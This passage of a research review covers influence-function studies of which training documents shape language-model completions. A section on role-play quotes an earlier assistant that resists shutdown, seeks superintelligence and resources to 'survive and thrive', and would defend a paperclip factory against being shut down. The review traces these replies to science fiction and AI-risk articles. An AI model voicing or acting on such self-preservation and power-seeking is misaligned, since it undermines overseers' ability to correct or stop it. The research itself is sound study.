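To test this, the researchers wrote new documents and calculated how much influence each would have. The calculation needs only a document's gradient, so it can score documents that weren't in the training data. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and another named the two components of a substance called gleem. Because the names were invented, the model could not have already known the facts.

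Different wordings of the Astrobia sentence kept a high score as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Without the name, the score fell almost to zero, and changes to the meaning also lowered it. When the name came first, the score was much lower, though not zero. Deleting the part about the first president of Astrobia from this reversed version did not change the score, so the remaining influence seems to come from the name alone. The experiment with gleem had the same result.

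Translation shows a similar pattern. The query prompt was an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion was its Mandarin translation. Most of the top 100 documents also had English text followed by Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order of the languages in these documents reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, the score fell from 0.116 to 0.030 nats, only about a factor of four, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Subtracting this as a rough baseline leaves 0.096 and 0.010, which is close to a factor of ten.

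They suggest this happens because a model handles the text it has read and the text it is about to produce in different layers. The lower layers begin to process "The first President of the United States was", and the upper layers work out the detailed prediction "George Washington". A document that begins with "George Washington was" reverses these roles, so training on it changes how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers predict the rest. Because different layers have separate weights, this training would not directly improve the prediction of his name.

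This explanation is plausible, but the experiments test the influence estimates without training a model on the Astrobia sentences. Grosse and colleagues say that full training might still generalise across word orders through nonlinear effects that the estimates miss. Some evidence from actual training is consistent with the estimates. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues, *The Reversal Curse*, whose full title reports that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

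## Top documents that share a theme or a procedure

Many top-ranked documents contain neither the completion's wording nor the fact it states. Some share only a few incidental words with the query, while others describe a similar situation in different words or demonstrate the method the completion uses. Which of these kinds rank highly depends a good deal on the model's size.

### From shared words to shared themes

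Grosse and colleagues ranked documents for the same queries with four models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, all the top 20 documents share short strings of words with the query but have little or no connection to its meaning. One is about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to existing without a bishop nearby. Another is about an Israeli government that has "no right to continue existing" without a majority.

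The top documents for the 52-billion-parameter model share few words with the query but are about survival or parting. The first is a science fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, seems lonely and asks the departing crew why they can't stay. In the second, a man dying of thirst in the desert encounters a snake.

Other queries show the same change. The table describes the documents that Grosse and colleagues chose to show, with their influence scores in nats.

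| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | Comment on parody and misinformation that contains "a race to the bottom", as the reply does (0.681) | Article on designing objectives for AI agents such as cleaning robots (0.126) |
| Spoof account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback, which the spoof mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit dividing a Scottish island (0.096) |
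| Word problem about selling clips | Legal dispute over clips that secured a lift (0.411) | Explanation that works out the average number of friends in a group (0.081) |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search written in Java (0.015) |

Some of these documents weren't the highest-ranked. The Java program came third, and Grosse and colleagues skipped five documents for the small model's word problem because they mostly repeated words such as "add". But the pattern doesn't depend on a few chosen cases. For the spoof, all of the small model's top 50 documents contain keywords such as "Nickelback", while the large model's top 50 are political satire, fake news and parodies.

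Grosse and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to summarise the top few documents for seven queries and explain how they related to the query. The workers, who knew nothing else about the experiment, found most of the documents relevant. However, they saw only highly ranked documents, so we don't know how often they would have found a connection to a random one.

Simple factual queries are an exception. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top documents for both models mention the index by name.

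Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise more abstractly, but Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that surface features affect influence more than meaning does. Their summary fits the smallest model and the sensitivity to word order, but doesn't fit the largest model's top documents well.

Part of the change may have a simpler cause. The assistant that wrote many of the completions was larger than any of the four models, so the smallest model would probably assign much of their wording a low probability. The counting example showed that another copy of a word has more influence when the model assigns that word a low probability, which may be why "Nickelback" dominates the small model's ranking. This would also help explain why the small model's scores in the table are 5 to 27 times as high as the large model's. Scoring completions that are about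 equally probable under both models would help separate this effect from a difference in how the models generalise.

### Influence across languages and layers

A document in another language can share a theme with a query but very few of its words. Grosse and colleagues took the top ten English documents for the shutdown query and for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". They translated the two queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same documents again. For the smallest model, the documents had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew steadily with model size and was clearest at 52 billion parameters.

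The small model's result follows from the earlier one. Its top documents for the shutdown query ranked high because they contained English words such as "existing", and those words don't appear in a Korean translation. The larger models' results are better evidence of shared meaning, though they come from only two queries.

EK-FAC treats layers separately, so Grosse and colleagues could also see which parts of the network the influence came from. They took the top 500 documents for each of 50 queries and divided the 52-billion-parameter model's layers into nine blocks. On average, each block contributed about the same amount, but individual queries differed:

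| Type of query | Layers with most of the influence |
|---|---|
| Memorised quotations and simple facts | Upper |
| Mathematics, programming and translation | Middle |
| Role-play | Middle, with some in the lower and upper layers |

The smallest model had a similar but less consistent pattern.

The team then rescored the top 10,000 documents for some queries using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. In one query, a user asks the assistant about its goals, and the assistant replies that it wants to become superintelligent and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive". With only the upper layers, the top document is about businesses that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive". With only the lower layers, it is about fake video and contains the word "superintelligent". With only the middle layers, it is an article arguing that a machine with a goal will want to preserve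 itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

For the inflation query, the top-ranked document for the middle layers lists several economic indicators but never mentions the Consumer Price Index. Ranking documents by only some of the layers can therefore lead to a different conclusion about how the model generalises. Many earlier studies calculated influence only for the final layer to save computation, and Grosse and colleagues warn that this probably misses important patterns.

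### Does role-played misalignment imitate training text?

In the shutdown and superintelligence queries, an early version of the assistant talked like an AI with dangerous goals of its own. In a third query, a user asked it to plan paperclip production as a superintelligent agent would, and its plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. The scenario alludes to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense.

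For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top documents for the shutdown query are mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things and often want to preserve themselves. For the paperclip and superintelligence queries, they are almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. For the smallest model, the document shown for the paperclip query is the word "paper" repeated over and over, and the one for the superintelligence query is about running a Minecraft server.

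Grosse and colleagues infer that the assistant was imitating how stories and articles portray such AIs. They think the imitation is abstract because they found no copied sentences. The man facing the snake is their most striking example because it suggests that a model can learn from a story about a human's wish to survive and express the same wish in an AI.

They contrast imitation with the possibility that the model represents an agent in detail and plans how to achieve that agent's goals. If planning had produced the replies, they would expect documents about complex plans to rank near the top, but they found none there. They call this "weak evidence" against planning and say they can't rule it out. A model might learn to plan from many documents, none of which would rank high on its own. They say the results "strongly support" imitation, and they argue from Occam's razor that there is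 no need to assume planning as well.

The evidence is stronger for where the content came from than for how the model used it. Training on an article about AIs that resist being switched off makes sentences about resisting more likely. A model that planned its reply could have learned from the same articles, since it would also need to know what such an AI might say. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Kowal and colleagues (2026), who found that standard influence scores tend to pick out examples related to general concepts in a query rather than to the specific trait a researcher is studying. So a document could rank high because it is about AI, whether or not it taught the model to role-play a dangerous one.

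The rankings also leave out fine-tuning, so they can't explain why the assistant gave these replies instead of others.

A controlled experiment supports one part of the inference. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. More synthetic documents about misaligned AI led to notably more misaligned behaviour, while more documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

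The experiment shows that text about AI can change how a model behaves, which the rankings alone could not establish. But it changed the amount of a whole category of text, so it doesn't confirm the influence of any particular story or article. It also doesn't show whether the models imitate or plan.

### Influence that carries over between questions

For role-play, a reader has to judge whether a document and a completion share a theme. Ruis and colleagues asked questions that need the same method but contain different numbers, and found a form of shared influence that is easier to measure.

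The 40 reasoning questions for the 7-billion-parameter model were 20 two-step arithmetic problems and 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The 35-billion-parameter model had the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose these tasks because the models could do them reliably, getting at least 80% of 100 test questions right. They chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

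Another 20 questions for each model served as controls. They looked like the factual or reasoning questions, but each prompt already contained the answer. One was "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" Another gave the height of the tallest mountain on the planet Zog and then asked for it.

The researchers compared questions in pairs by correlating the two sets of scores for all 5 million documents. A high correlation means that documents that help or hurt on one question tend to do the same on the other. The size of the correlation matters more than its statistical significance, because with 5 million independent documents even a correlation of 0.001 would pass the usual test.

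For the smaller model, the correlation between two slope questions averaged 0.32, while the correlation between a slope question and the control about the slope of −22 averaged only 0.05. The correlation between two factual questions averaged 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one.

Ruis and colleagues also counted the pairs of questions within each type whose correlation exceeded a threshold. The threshold for each type was the highest correlation between any of its questions and a different kind of question, such as a control.

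| Model and type of question | Pairs above the threshold | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion, slopes | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 7 billion, slopes | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| 7 billion, arithmetic | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 35 billion, linear equations | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| 7 billion, facts | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| 35 billion, facts | none | below the threshold |

The linear equations give much weaker evidence than the slopes. Their average correlation was 0.16, and few pairs had higher correlations than the controls. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features mainly explain this result, and note that the model was also less reliable at solving these equations.

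### What the top documents for reasoning contain

The researchers divided the scores by gradient length and then read the top documents for the slope questions. Documents showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger model. One of these documents is a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line, and another is a multiple-choice question about the formula $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$.

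There were only 20 such documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations, and many ranked high for several questions. The smaller model's top-100 lists included 18 of them, 38 times in all. The larger model's lists included only 8, but these appeared 51 times, or for about six questions each on average. A few pages that explain the method seem to have helped with many different pairs of points. The count covers only the top 100, so it doesn't show how many other explanations of slopes ranked near zero or at the bottom.

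Ruis and colleagues also used Command R+, the language model that had searched for answers, to label how the top 500 documents related to each reasoning question. For arithmetic questions, it often labeled documents as containing similar operations on other numbers. They discarded the label for documents that explain their reasoning step by step because Command R+ applied it to almost every document.

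The labels for linear equations fit the procedural account less well. Command R+ chose labels for unsolved linear equations 13,434 times, but chose the label for solved ones only 2,415 times. These documents may have helped with notation more than with method.

The researchers then compared the sources of the top 50 documents with those of the training data as a whole. The table shows each source's share of the top 50 divided by its share of the training data.

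| Questions and source | 7 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, StackExchange | 50 | 62 |
| Reasoning, maths and trivia | 24 | 21 |
| Facts, maths and trivia | 27 | 16 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 5 | 6 |

StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming and mathematics. Papers from the arXiv repository were also over-represented for reasoning questions. Other code became more important further down the ranking. Among the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents for reasoning questions, it was about twice as common as in the training data, while for factual questions it was about half as common.

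Code seems to have strong effects on this kind of text in general, and these effects aren't always helpful. StackExchange and other code were also over-represented for the reasoning controls, which need no reasoning, and code is just as over-represented at the bottom of the rankings. These results therefore don't establish that models learn to reason from code.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics and code. Most of the examples that helped the model with mathematics were mathematical, but code also contributed noticeably. This partly agrees with Ruis and colleagues, though it concerns fine-tuning data rather than pretraining documents.

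### The argument that models learn procedures

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models solve these problems by combining procedures learned from many documents, which they contrast with retrieving stored answers. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Influence scores show which documents a model relies on for a completion.
2. A model that retrieved its working would rely on documents containing the results of the steps. These documents would differ from question to question, as they do for facts.
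3. The results rarely appear among the top documents for reasoning questions, even when they are in the candidate pool, whereas the answers to factual questions appear more often.
4. A document's influence carries over to questions that use the same method with different numbers, but mostly not to questions that only look similar.
5. Many top documents explain or demonstrate the method.
6. Individual documents usually have less influence per nat on reasoning than on facts, which suggests that the models draw on a broader set of documents.

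They describe this as evidence rather than proof. They claim that reasoning from procedures appears to be possible "in principle", but accept that models may still retrieve answers that appear often enough in training.

It is unclear whether influence carries over because of the method, which weakens the argument. Two slope questions given to the larger model had a correlation of 0.89, but their completions were identical except for the numbers. Two slope questions given to the smaller model had a correlation of 0.55. Their completions used the same formula and had the same answer, −22, but one had fewer line breaks. Two factual questions, about the symbol for gold and the larva of a housefly, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both completions were short sentences with the answer in quotation marks. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that formatting drives part of the correlation.

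It isn't the whole explanation, since two controls with very different completions, one about the slope of a line and the other about bananas on a tree, still had a correlation of 0.35. Documents with negative scores accounted for more of this correlation than those with positive scores.

The way scores add up makes the shared wording especially important. A completion's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a document's influence score can be split into two parts:

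$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=\mathcal{I}_{\text{wording}}(z)+\mathcal{I}_{\text{numbers}}(z)$$

Most of a worked slope calculation is standard wording, such as "Substituting the values into the formula", and only a few tokens are numbers specific to the question. Suppose the wording contributes equally to a document's scores for two questions and accounts for 80% of the variation in scores, while the contributions from the numbers are unrelated. The correlation would then be 0.8, even if the model had retrieved every number from a different document. A high correlation therefore shows that the questions share something, but not that the model calculates the numbers by a general method. Scoring only the tokens that give the results of each step would test this more directly.

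The controls don't fully solve this problem because they resemble the reasoning questions mainly in their prompts, while the scores depend on the completions. The completion in the control about the slope of −22 does explain that a slope is the change in y divided by the change in x. If knowing that formula were the main reason slope questions correlate with each other, we might expect this control's correlation with them to be higher than 0.05. A control laid out like a worked calculation but containing no real calculation would be more informative.

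The numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model's handling of numbers may depend on the attention layers, which their scores leave out. To work out a slope, for example, a model has to find the right coordinates in the prompt.

Sindlinger and colleagues object more generally that neither this study nor other work on large models isolated the property under study, so a document could rank high because of another feature that often occurs with it. For example, a page about slopes contains a procedure, but it also contains mathematical notation, short lines and words such as "slope".

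Despite these problems, the slope results are good evidence against the simplest kind of retrieval, in which each answer depends on a document containing the same calculation. The JavaScript function contains no answer to copy, but its method resembles the one in the completions. The evidence is weaker for arithmetic and weakest for linear equations.

Other research also shows that the proposed kind of learning can happen. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained small models on artificial data generated by simple algorithms before teaching them other tasks. Different kinds of data improved different skills, and some of this training helped with multiplication more than pretraining on ordinary web text did. The artificial data are very different from web explanations of slopes, so this result supports the general idea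 more than the specific account. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the original study because its pretraining data are private.

### Why two models disagree about the same documents

The scores from Ruis and colleagues' two models had an average correlation of only 0.02 for the same prompts. For the slope questions alone it was 0.03, even though slopes had some of the highest correlations within each model. If models learn a procedure from the documents that explain it, we might expect two models trained on the same data to have more similar rankings.

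The two models agree more at the very top of the slope rankings than these figures suggest. Their lists together contain 20 distinct documents that explain slopes, 18 in one model's lists and 8 in the other's, so 6 appear in both. The models also usually wrote different completions for the same prompt, which would lower the correlation. That can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the scores also differed for the capital of Belgium, where the two completions were identical.

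Ruis and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a real difference between the models. They connect it to Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models rely on more abstractly related documents. The same document could help a small model through its wording and a larger one through its subject, or help only one of them.

Alternatively, the estimates may be unreliable. High correlations within one model don't rule this out, because two completions with nearly the same gradient will have nearly the same scores even if the curvature matrix is inaccurate. Both sets of scores can then contain the same errors. A second model has its own curvature matrix and its own errors.

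By a rough calculation, errors of the size measured in a small language model are not enough to explain the result. Bao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between EK-FAC and a more exact method in that model. If each model's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the true influence, and their errors were independent, two models that truly agreed would still show a correlation of about 0.37 (0.61 × 0.61). For that correlation to fall to 0.02, each model's scores would need a correlation of only about 0.14 with the true influence. But nobody has measured the errors at 7 or 35 billion parameters, and unrelated documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings.

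Retraining experiments suggest that size alone doesn't usually cause such strong disagreement. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on each of ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. A dataset that was good for a model with 57 million parameters was generally also good for one with 760 million. Agreement was weaker for SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, particularly with the smallest models.

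These experiments changed the whole training set, so differences between individual documents could average out. They also compared much smaller models than Ruis and colleagues did. In a separate test on image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the influence of individual training images and found that the most helpful and most harmful ones largely overlapped between models of different sizes. Scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest model's behaviour nearly as well as its own scores did. But even the largest model's own scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the results of retraining, so much of the individual influence remained unexplained.

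Both explanations probably contribute, but the available evidence doesn't show how much each one does. A useful test would be to train two models of the same size on the same documents from different random starting points. If their scores were also nearly uncorrelated, the difference in size would not be the main cause.

Until that is clear, a ranking from one model is weak evidence about another model. This affects Grosse and colleagues' role-play results, because the assistant that wrote the replies was larger than the models they used to rank the documents. They say they aren't sure how far their conclusions apply to the assistant.

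## What the lowest-ranked documents show

The documents at the bottom of an influence ranking make the completion less likely. Irrelevant documents have scores near zero, so they rank between the documents that make the completion more likely and those that make it less likely, rather than last as they would in a search engine. If a pool of 5 million documents has about as many positive scores as negative ones, a page unrelated to the query should rank around 2.5 million.

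Grosse and colleagues list the names that earlier researchers gave to documents at the two ends of the ranking. Koh and Liang called them helpful and harmful, the inventors of TracIn called them proponents and opponents, and others called them excitatory and inhibitory. "Harmful" is the most misleading of these names, because it refers only to a document's effect on the probability of one completion. A harmful document can be accurate, well written and good for the model in every other respect.

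The lowest-ranked documents don't always have negative scores. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a paper on language tutoring for low-resource languages, used gradient similarity to score fine-tuning examples and averaged each example's scores over a validation set. Most of the averages were positive, which is unsurprising when every example teaches much the same task. An example well below the middle of such a ranking may still help, so the scores are worth checking as well as the ranks.

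### Why a closely related document can rank last

The invented lighthouse query had the prompt "The architect of the Tarnwick lighthouse was" and the completion "Agnes Dunmore". The table shows where five invented documents should rank for this query.

| Document | Expected place |
|---|---|
| "The architect of the Tarnwick lighthouse was Agnes Dunmore, then aged 34." | Top |
| "The architect of the Tarnwick lighthouse was Henry Pell." | Bottom |
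| "The architect of the Tarnwick lighthouse was paid £400 for her drawings." | Bottom |
| "TARNWICK. Lit 1871. Height 31 m. Architect: Dunmore, A." | Hard to predict |
| "Beat the eggs and sugar until pale." | Middle |

The sentence about Henry Pell has the same context as the query but a different continuation. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so training that makes "Henry" more likely after "was" must make other tokens less likely, and "Agnes" has the most probability to lose.

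The sentence about the £400 has the same effect, even though it is true, is about the right person, and doesn't contradict the completion. It trains the model to continue with "paid", which competes with "Agnes" just as "Henry" does. In the counting example, documents with B or C had negative scores for the same reason.

The register entry agrees with the completion but has a different format. It could help by linking the lighthouse with the name Dunmore, or hurt a little by teaching the model to put the surname first. Which effect is stronger depends on how far the model treats "Architect:" and "The architect of the Tarnwick lighthouse was" as the same context, which a larger model would probably do more than a small one. The recipe shares no context with the query, so training on it has almost no effect on the model's prediction of the architect's name, and its small score could be positive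 or negative.

Real documents are harder to place because a score adds up the effects of hundreds of tokens. Even one short sentence can have mixed effects. A document that names the architect as Agnes Pell makes "Agnes" more likely after "was" and "Dunmore" less likely after "Agnes". If the model was unsure of the first name but confident of the surname that follows it, the document could have a positive score despite naming the wrong person.

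A competing document can also have a much larger effect than a supporting one. Suppose that 40 training documents contain the prompt, that 30 of them continue with Agnes Dunmore and 10 with Henry Pell, and that the model simply counts them. It then gives Agnes Dunmore a probability $p$ of 0.75. With $n$ documents containing the prompt, the influence scores are approximately

$$\text{supporting document: }\frac{1-p}{np}\qquad\qquad\text{competing document: }-\frac{1}{n}$$

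One more document naming Dunmore therefore scores about +0.008 nats, and one more naming Pell scores −0.025 nats, three times the magnitude. If $p$ were 0.99, a competing document would have 99 times the effect of a supporting one. These ratios won't hold exactly for large language models, which also learn from similar contexts. But when a model already gives a completion high probability, we should expect one more document that contradicts the completion to have more influence than one more that supports it.

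When the completion is wrong, documents that support the wrong answer should rank at the top and those that give the correct answer at the bottom. If the model had answered "Henry Pell", the document naming Agnes Dunmore would belong at the bottom. Ruis and colleagues tested models on factual questions, and each model got half of them wrong. In their plain-language account, they report that for these wrongly answered questions they found the correct answer among the top documents only once for each model. This is expected if continuations compete, since a document with the correct answer should lower the probability of a wrong one. They searched the top 500 documents for answers but not the bottom 500, where the correct answers might have been.

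### What researchers have found at the bottom

There is little published evidence about negative influence in language models. Grosse and colleagues left out negative scores. Even for highly influential documents, Sindlinger and colleagues describe their November 2026 work as the first systematic test of whether such documents have properties relevant to the output. Most of what researchers have reported about the lowest-ranked documents comes from Ruis and colleagues, who studied two models trained on private data. They put some of the top and bottom documents for each query in an online demo, but analysed how documents relate to the questions only for the top ones. For the bottom ones, they looked mainly at where the documents came from.

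The researchers counted the sources of the top and bottom 50, 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 documents and compared them with the training data as a whole. The patterns at the bottom were "almost identical" to those at the top. For reasoning questions, StackExchange was again more than ten times as common as in the training data. Other code and a source that combines arXiv papers with Markdown text were at least twice as common in the wider counts, up to 50,000 documents. For factual questions, Wikipedia and the maths and trivia data were again over-represented.

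A source labelled as code can contain a lot of prose, so the researchers also classified the documents by content. For the smaller model's reasoning questions, they took the 500 documents that appeared most often in the top 5,000 and the 500 that appeared most often in the bottom 5,000. Code made up the vast majority of both groups but only a small part of random samples of the same size.

Competing continuations could explain why the same kind of text appears at both ends of the ranking. A model working out (7 − 4) × 7 writes "7 - 4 = 3". Worked solutions on StackExchange often continue such an expression with an equals sign and the result, but a line of code may continue it with a semicolon or a closing bracket. Both contain contexts that matter for the completion, and the text that follows those contexts determines whether the document's influence is positive or negative. A recipe contains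 hardly any such contexts, so it ranks in the middle.

A simpler explanation is that some documents have large gradients and therefore get extreme scores of either sign. Ruis and colleagues divided the scores by gradient length before this analysis, which should have removed much of that effect. They leave open which kinds of code help with reasoning and which hurt. Until that is known, the presence of code among the lowest-ranked documents is not a reason to remove it from the training data.

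The lowest-ranked documents for the reasoning controls came from a similar mix of sources, so much of the pattern seems to come from the style or subject of the completions rather than from reasoning. The arXiv and Markdown source was much less over-represented for these controls, so Ruis and colleagues suggest that it may be more specifically connected with reasoning.

In one example, an arithmetic answer is split between the documents ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351 out of 5 million. Ruis and colleagues describe both documents as uninfluential or negatively influential. However, the first ranks above 82% of the pool and probably has a small positive score. Only 2,649 documents rank below the second, so its score is almost certainly negative and large in magnitude compared with most others.

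The second document contains a correct step but seems to make the completion less likely. The step may be a tiny part of a page whose other tokens favor different completions, or the calculation may appear in a different form. The influence estimate may also be wrong. One document isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows that a document with the right content can rank at the bottom as well as the top.

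Other bottom documents may have little to do with the particular question. The control questions about a slope and about bananas had correlated scores despite very different completions. The correlation was 0.44 among documents with negative scores and only about 0.2 among those with positive scores. Ruis and colleagues suggest that some documents may have a negative influence on this whole type of completion. For example, both completions are plain English sentences that restate the prompt, so text that rarely continues in that way could make both less likely. This evidence comes from a single pair of questions, which they chose because its correlation was surprising.

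If a document ranks at the bottom for many unrelated queries, its content probably doesn't explain its score for any one of them.

### Are negative scores as large as positive ones?

Within each model, Ruis and colleagues found much the same pattern of influence in the negative half of the ranking as in the positive half. The two ends of the ranking differed more when the researchers compared the larger model with the smaller one. For questions given to both models, they took the 50,000 most positive and the 50,000 most negative scores and divided the larger model's scores by the smaller model's, ignoring the sign.

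| Questions and end of ranking | Average ratio | Share of scores that were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, top | 1.9 | 81% |
| Facts, bottom | 0.85 | 20% |
| Reasoning, top | 1.3 | 54% |
| Reasoning, bottom | 1.53 | 81% |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model can learn more from the same documents, mainly for factual questions. This fits the scores at the top of the factual rankings, but it doesn't explain why the negative scores in those rankings are smaller for the larger model. Dividing scores by the completion's information content doesn't explain it either, since that changes both ends of a query's ranking by the same factor. The difference between the two ends may be real, but the comparison includes only 16 factual questions, so it is not strong evidence of a general pattern.

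### Removing the bottom documents

If negative scores are correct, a model trained without the lowest-ranked documents should give the chosen completions a higher probability. Ruis and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model on 4,656 training examples from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and scored these examples by their influence on 50 validation examples. They then removed the training examples with the most negative scores, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, and measured its perplexity on the same 50 validation examples. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better. They averaged each result over five runs with the data in different orders.

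| Number removed | Random choice | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27.40 | 26.73 | 25.96 |
| 100 | 26.24 | 25.48 | 24.78 |
| 200 | 25.22 | 24.36 | 23.52 |
| 300 | 24.85 | 23.94 | 23.32 |

Perplexity was 23.32 after removing the 300 examples chosen by EK-FAC and 24.85 after removing 300 random ones. This gap, about 0.06 nats per token, is much larger than the variation between runs. EK-FAC also did better than gradient similarity at every size, so the curvature correction seems to have helped.

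However, the random-removal results are odd. Perplexity falls from 27.40 to 24.85 as the number of randomly removed examples rises from 50 to 300. Those extra 250 examples are only about 5% of the data, and there is no obvious reason why removing them should improve the model so much. In the matching test on the top documents, which the researchers describe as otherwise identical, perplexity after random removal stayed between 22.09 and 22.20. The two baselines should be nearly equal, but at 50 examples they differ by more than 5 points, over three times the gap between EK-FAC and random removal.

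The numbers in the first column may actually be the numbers of examples kept, since the caption to the researchers' graph of these results describes the experiment as "retaining top influential queries instead (removing most negatively influential)". That would explain the baseline. A model fine-tuned on 50 random examples would be worse than one fine-tuned on 300, and both would be worse than a model fine-tuned on nearly the whole set, which has a perplexity of about 22.1.

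Under that reading, the experiment shows that the examples with the most positive scores make better training data than random ones. It would provide very little evidence about negative scores, because almost all the discarded examples would come from the middle of the ranking. The main text and the table's title clearly describe removing the bottom documents, so this reading may be wrong. But the result is weak support for negative scores until someone explains the baseline or repeats the test. Even a clean result would come from fine-tuning a small model, where attribution is much easier than in pretraining.

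### Why Grosse and colleagues studied only positive scores

Grosse and colleagues wanted to know which documents had taught a model to produce a particular reply, so they looked for the ones that most increase the reply's probability. They studied only positive scores and gave no separate reason for leaving out the rest. This was sensible for their question, because a list of documents that made a reply less likely wouldn't show whether the model had copied the reply or learned it from a broader theme.

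When an assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down, the lowest-ranked documents might include stories about machines that accept being switched off. They might also include dialogues that begin in a similar way and then turn to another subject. The stories would be evidence about what restrains the behaviour, while the dialogues would only show competition between continuations. Someone would have to read the documents to find out which kind they are.

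The scores of individual tokens don't help much in telling these apart. Grosse and colleagues used them to find the influential part of a document, but learned very little from whether a token's contribution was positive or negative.

Each contribution is harder to interpret because it also reflects the surrounding text. A positive contribution at one word and a negative one at the next may be two parts of the same change. In the document about Henry Pell, the most negative token might not be the "was" before his name.

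Editing the document would be a better test. An analyst could replace "Henry Pell" with "Agnes Dunmore", change nothing else, and recalculate the score. If the score went from strongly negative to positive, the competing name was responsible for the negative score. Grosse and colleagues used the same technique to study word order.

### Ranking by absolute change

Some researchers keep the documents with negative scores but ignore the sign. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) rank training passages by the strength of their connection to a generated text, in either direction. With their method, DABGO, they reverse the usual question and ask how training on the generated text would affect the model's loss on each training passage.

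They make two copies of the finished model. They train one for ten steps to make the generated text more likely, which gives parameters $\theta_-$, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, which gives $\theta_+$. The score of a training passage $z$ is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies:

$$\text{score}(z)=\big|\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_-)-\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_+)\,\big|$$

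For small steps, the difference inside the absolute value bars is approximately a negative constant times the ordinary influence score, computed with a simplified curvature matrix that ignores interactions between parameters. The difference is negative for a passage that supports the generated text, because its loss is lower under $\theta_-$, and positive for a competing passage. Taking the absolute value puts both kinds at the top.

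Berdoz and colleagues justify this by arguing that influence on open-ended text is "not necessarily unidirectional". They also ignore direction when evaluating the method, training the model for one more step on the top passages and measuring the size of the relative change in the generated text's probability. For a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the average change with the top 20 passages was 76.7% for DABGO, 68.3% for BM25, 10.3% for TrackStar and 8.9% for random passages. DABGO's average exceeded 100% with its top one and top three passages, so some of those changes must have been increases, because a probability can't fall by more than 100%. Below 100%, a passage that nearly doubles the probability scores about the same as one that nearly eliminates it.

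A retraining test on a second small model, trained on Project Gutenberg books, suggests that most of the influence at the top of DABGO's rankings was positive. For four generated texts, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the generated text was consistently higher than when they removed the passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a text-embedding search. If the top passages had mainly been competing passages, removing them should have lowered the loss.

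That may not be true for completions the model is sure of. In the lighthouse example with 40 documents, ranking by absolute change would put all 10 documents that name Henry Pell above all 30 that name Agnes Dunmore. Someone looking for the source of the model's answer would first have to read every document that gives a different answer. The generated texts in the retraining test were long passages sampled from a small model, which would rarely have been so confident about the next word.

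Ranking by absolute value is reasonable for finding every document that affects a completion, including those that contradict it. It is a poor basis for paying rights holders, because it would credit them for text that made the completion less likely. DABGO's users could avoid this problem by keeping the sign of the difference, which the method already calculates.

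## Whether top documents carry the property they seem to explain

An influence score applies to a whole document and doesn't show which features of the document produced the score. A page of slope exercises could rank near the top for a slope question because of its layout or vocabulary, and it might rank just as high if its explanation of slopes were wrong.

### Documents with no visible connection

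Sometimes a top-ranked document has no apparent connection to the completion. If a page about a lunar eclipse ranked first for a question about slope, it might share something with the calculation, such as pairs of numbers, or its score might be an error. Such an error would also cast doubt on rankings that look sensible, because the same kind of error could raise a page about mathematics, which a reader would accept without question.

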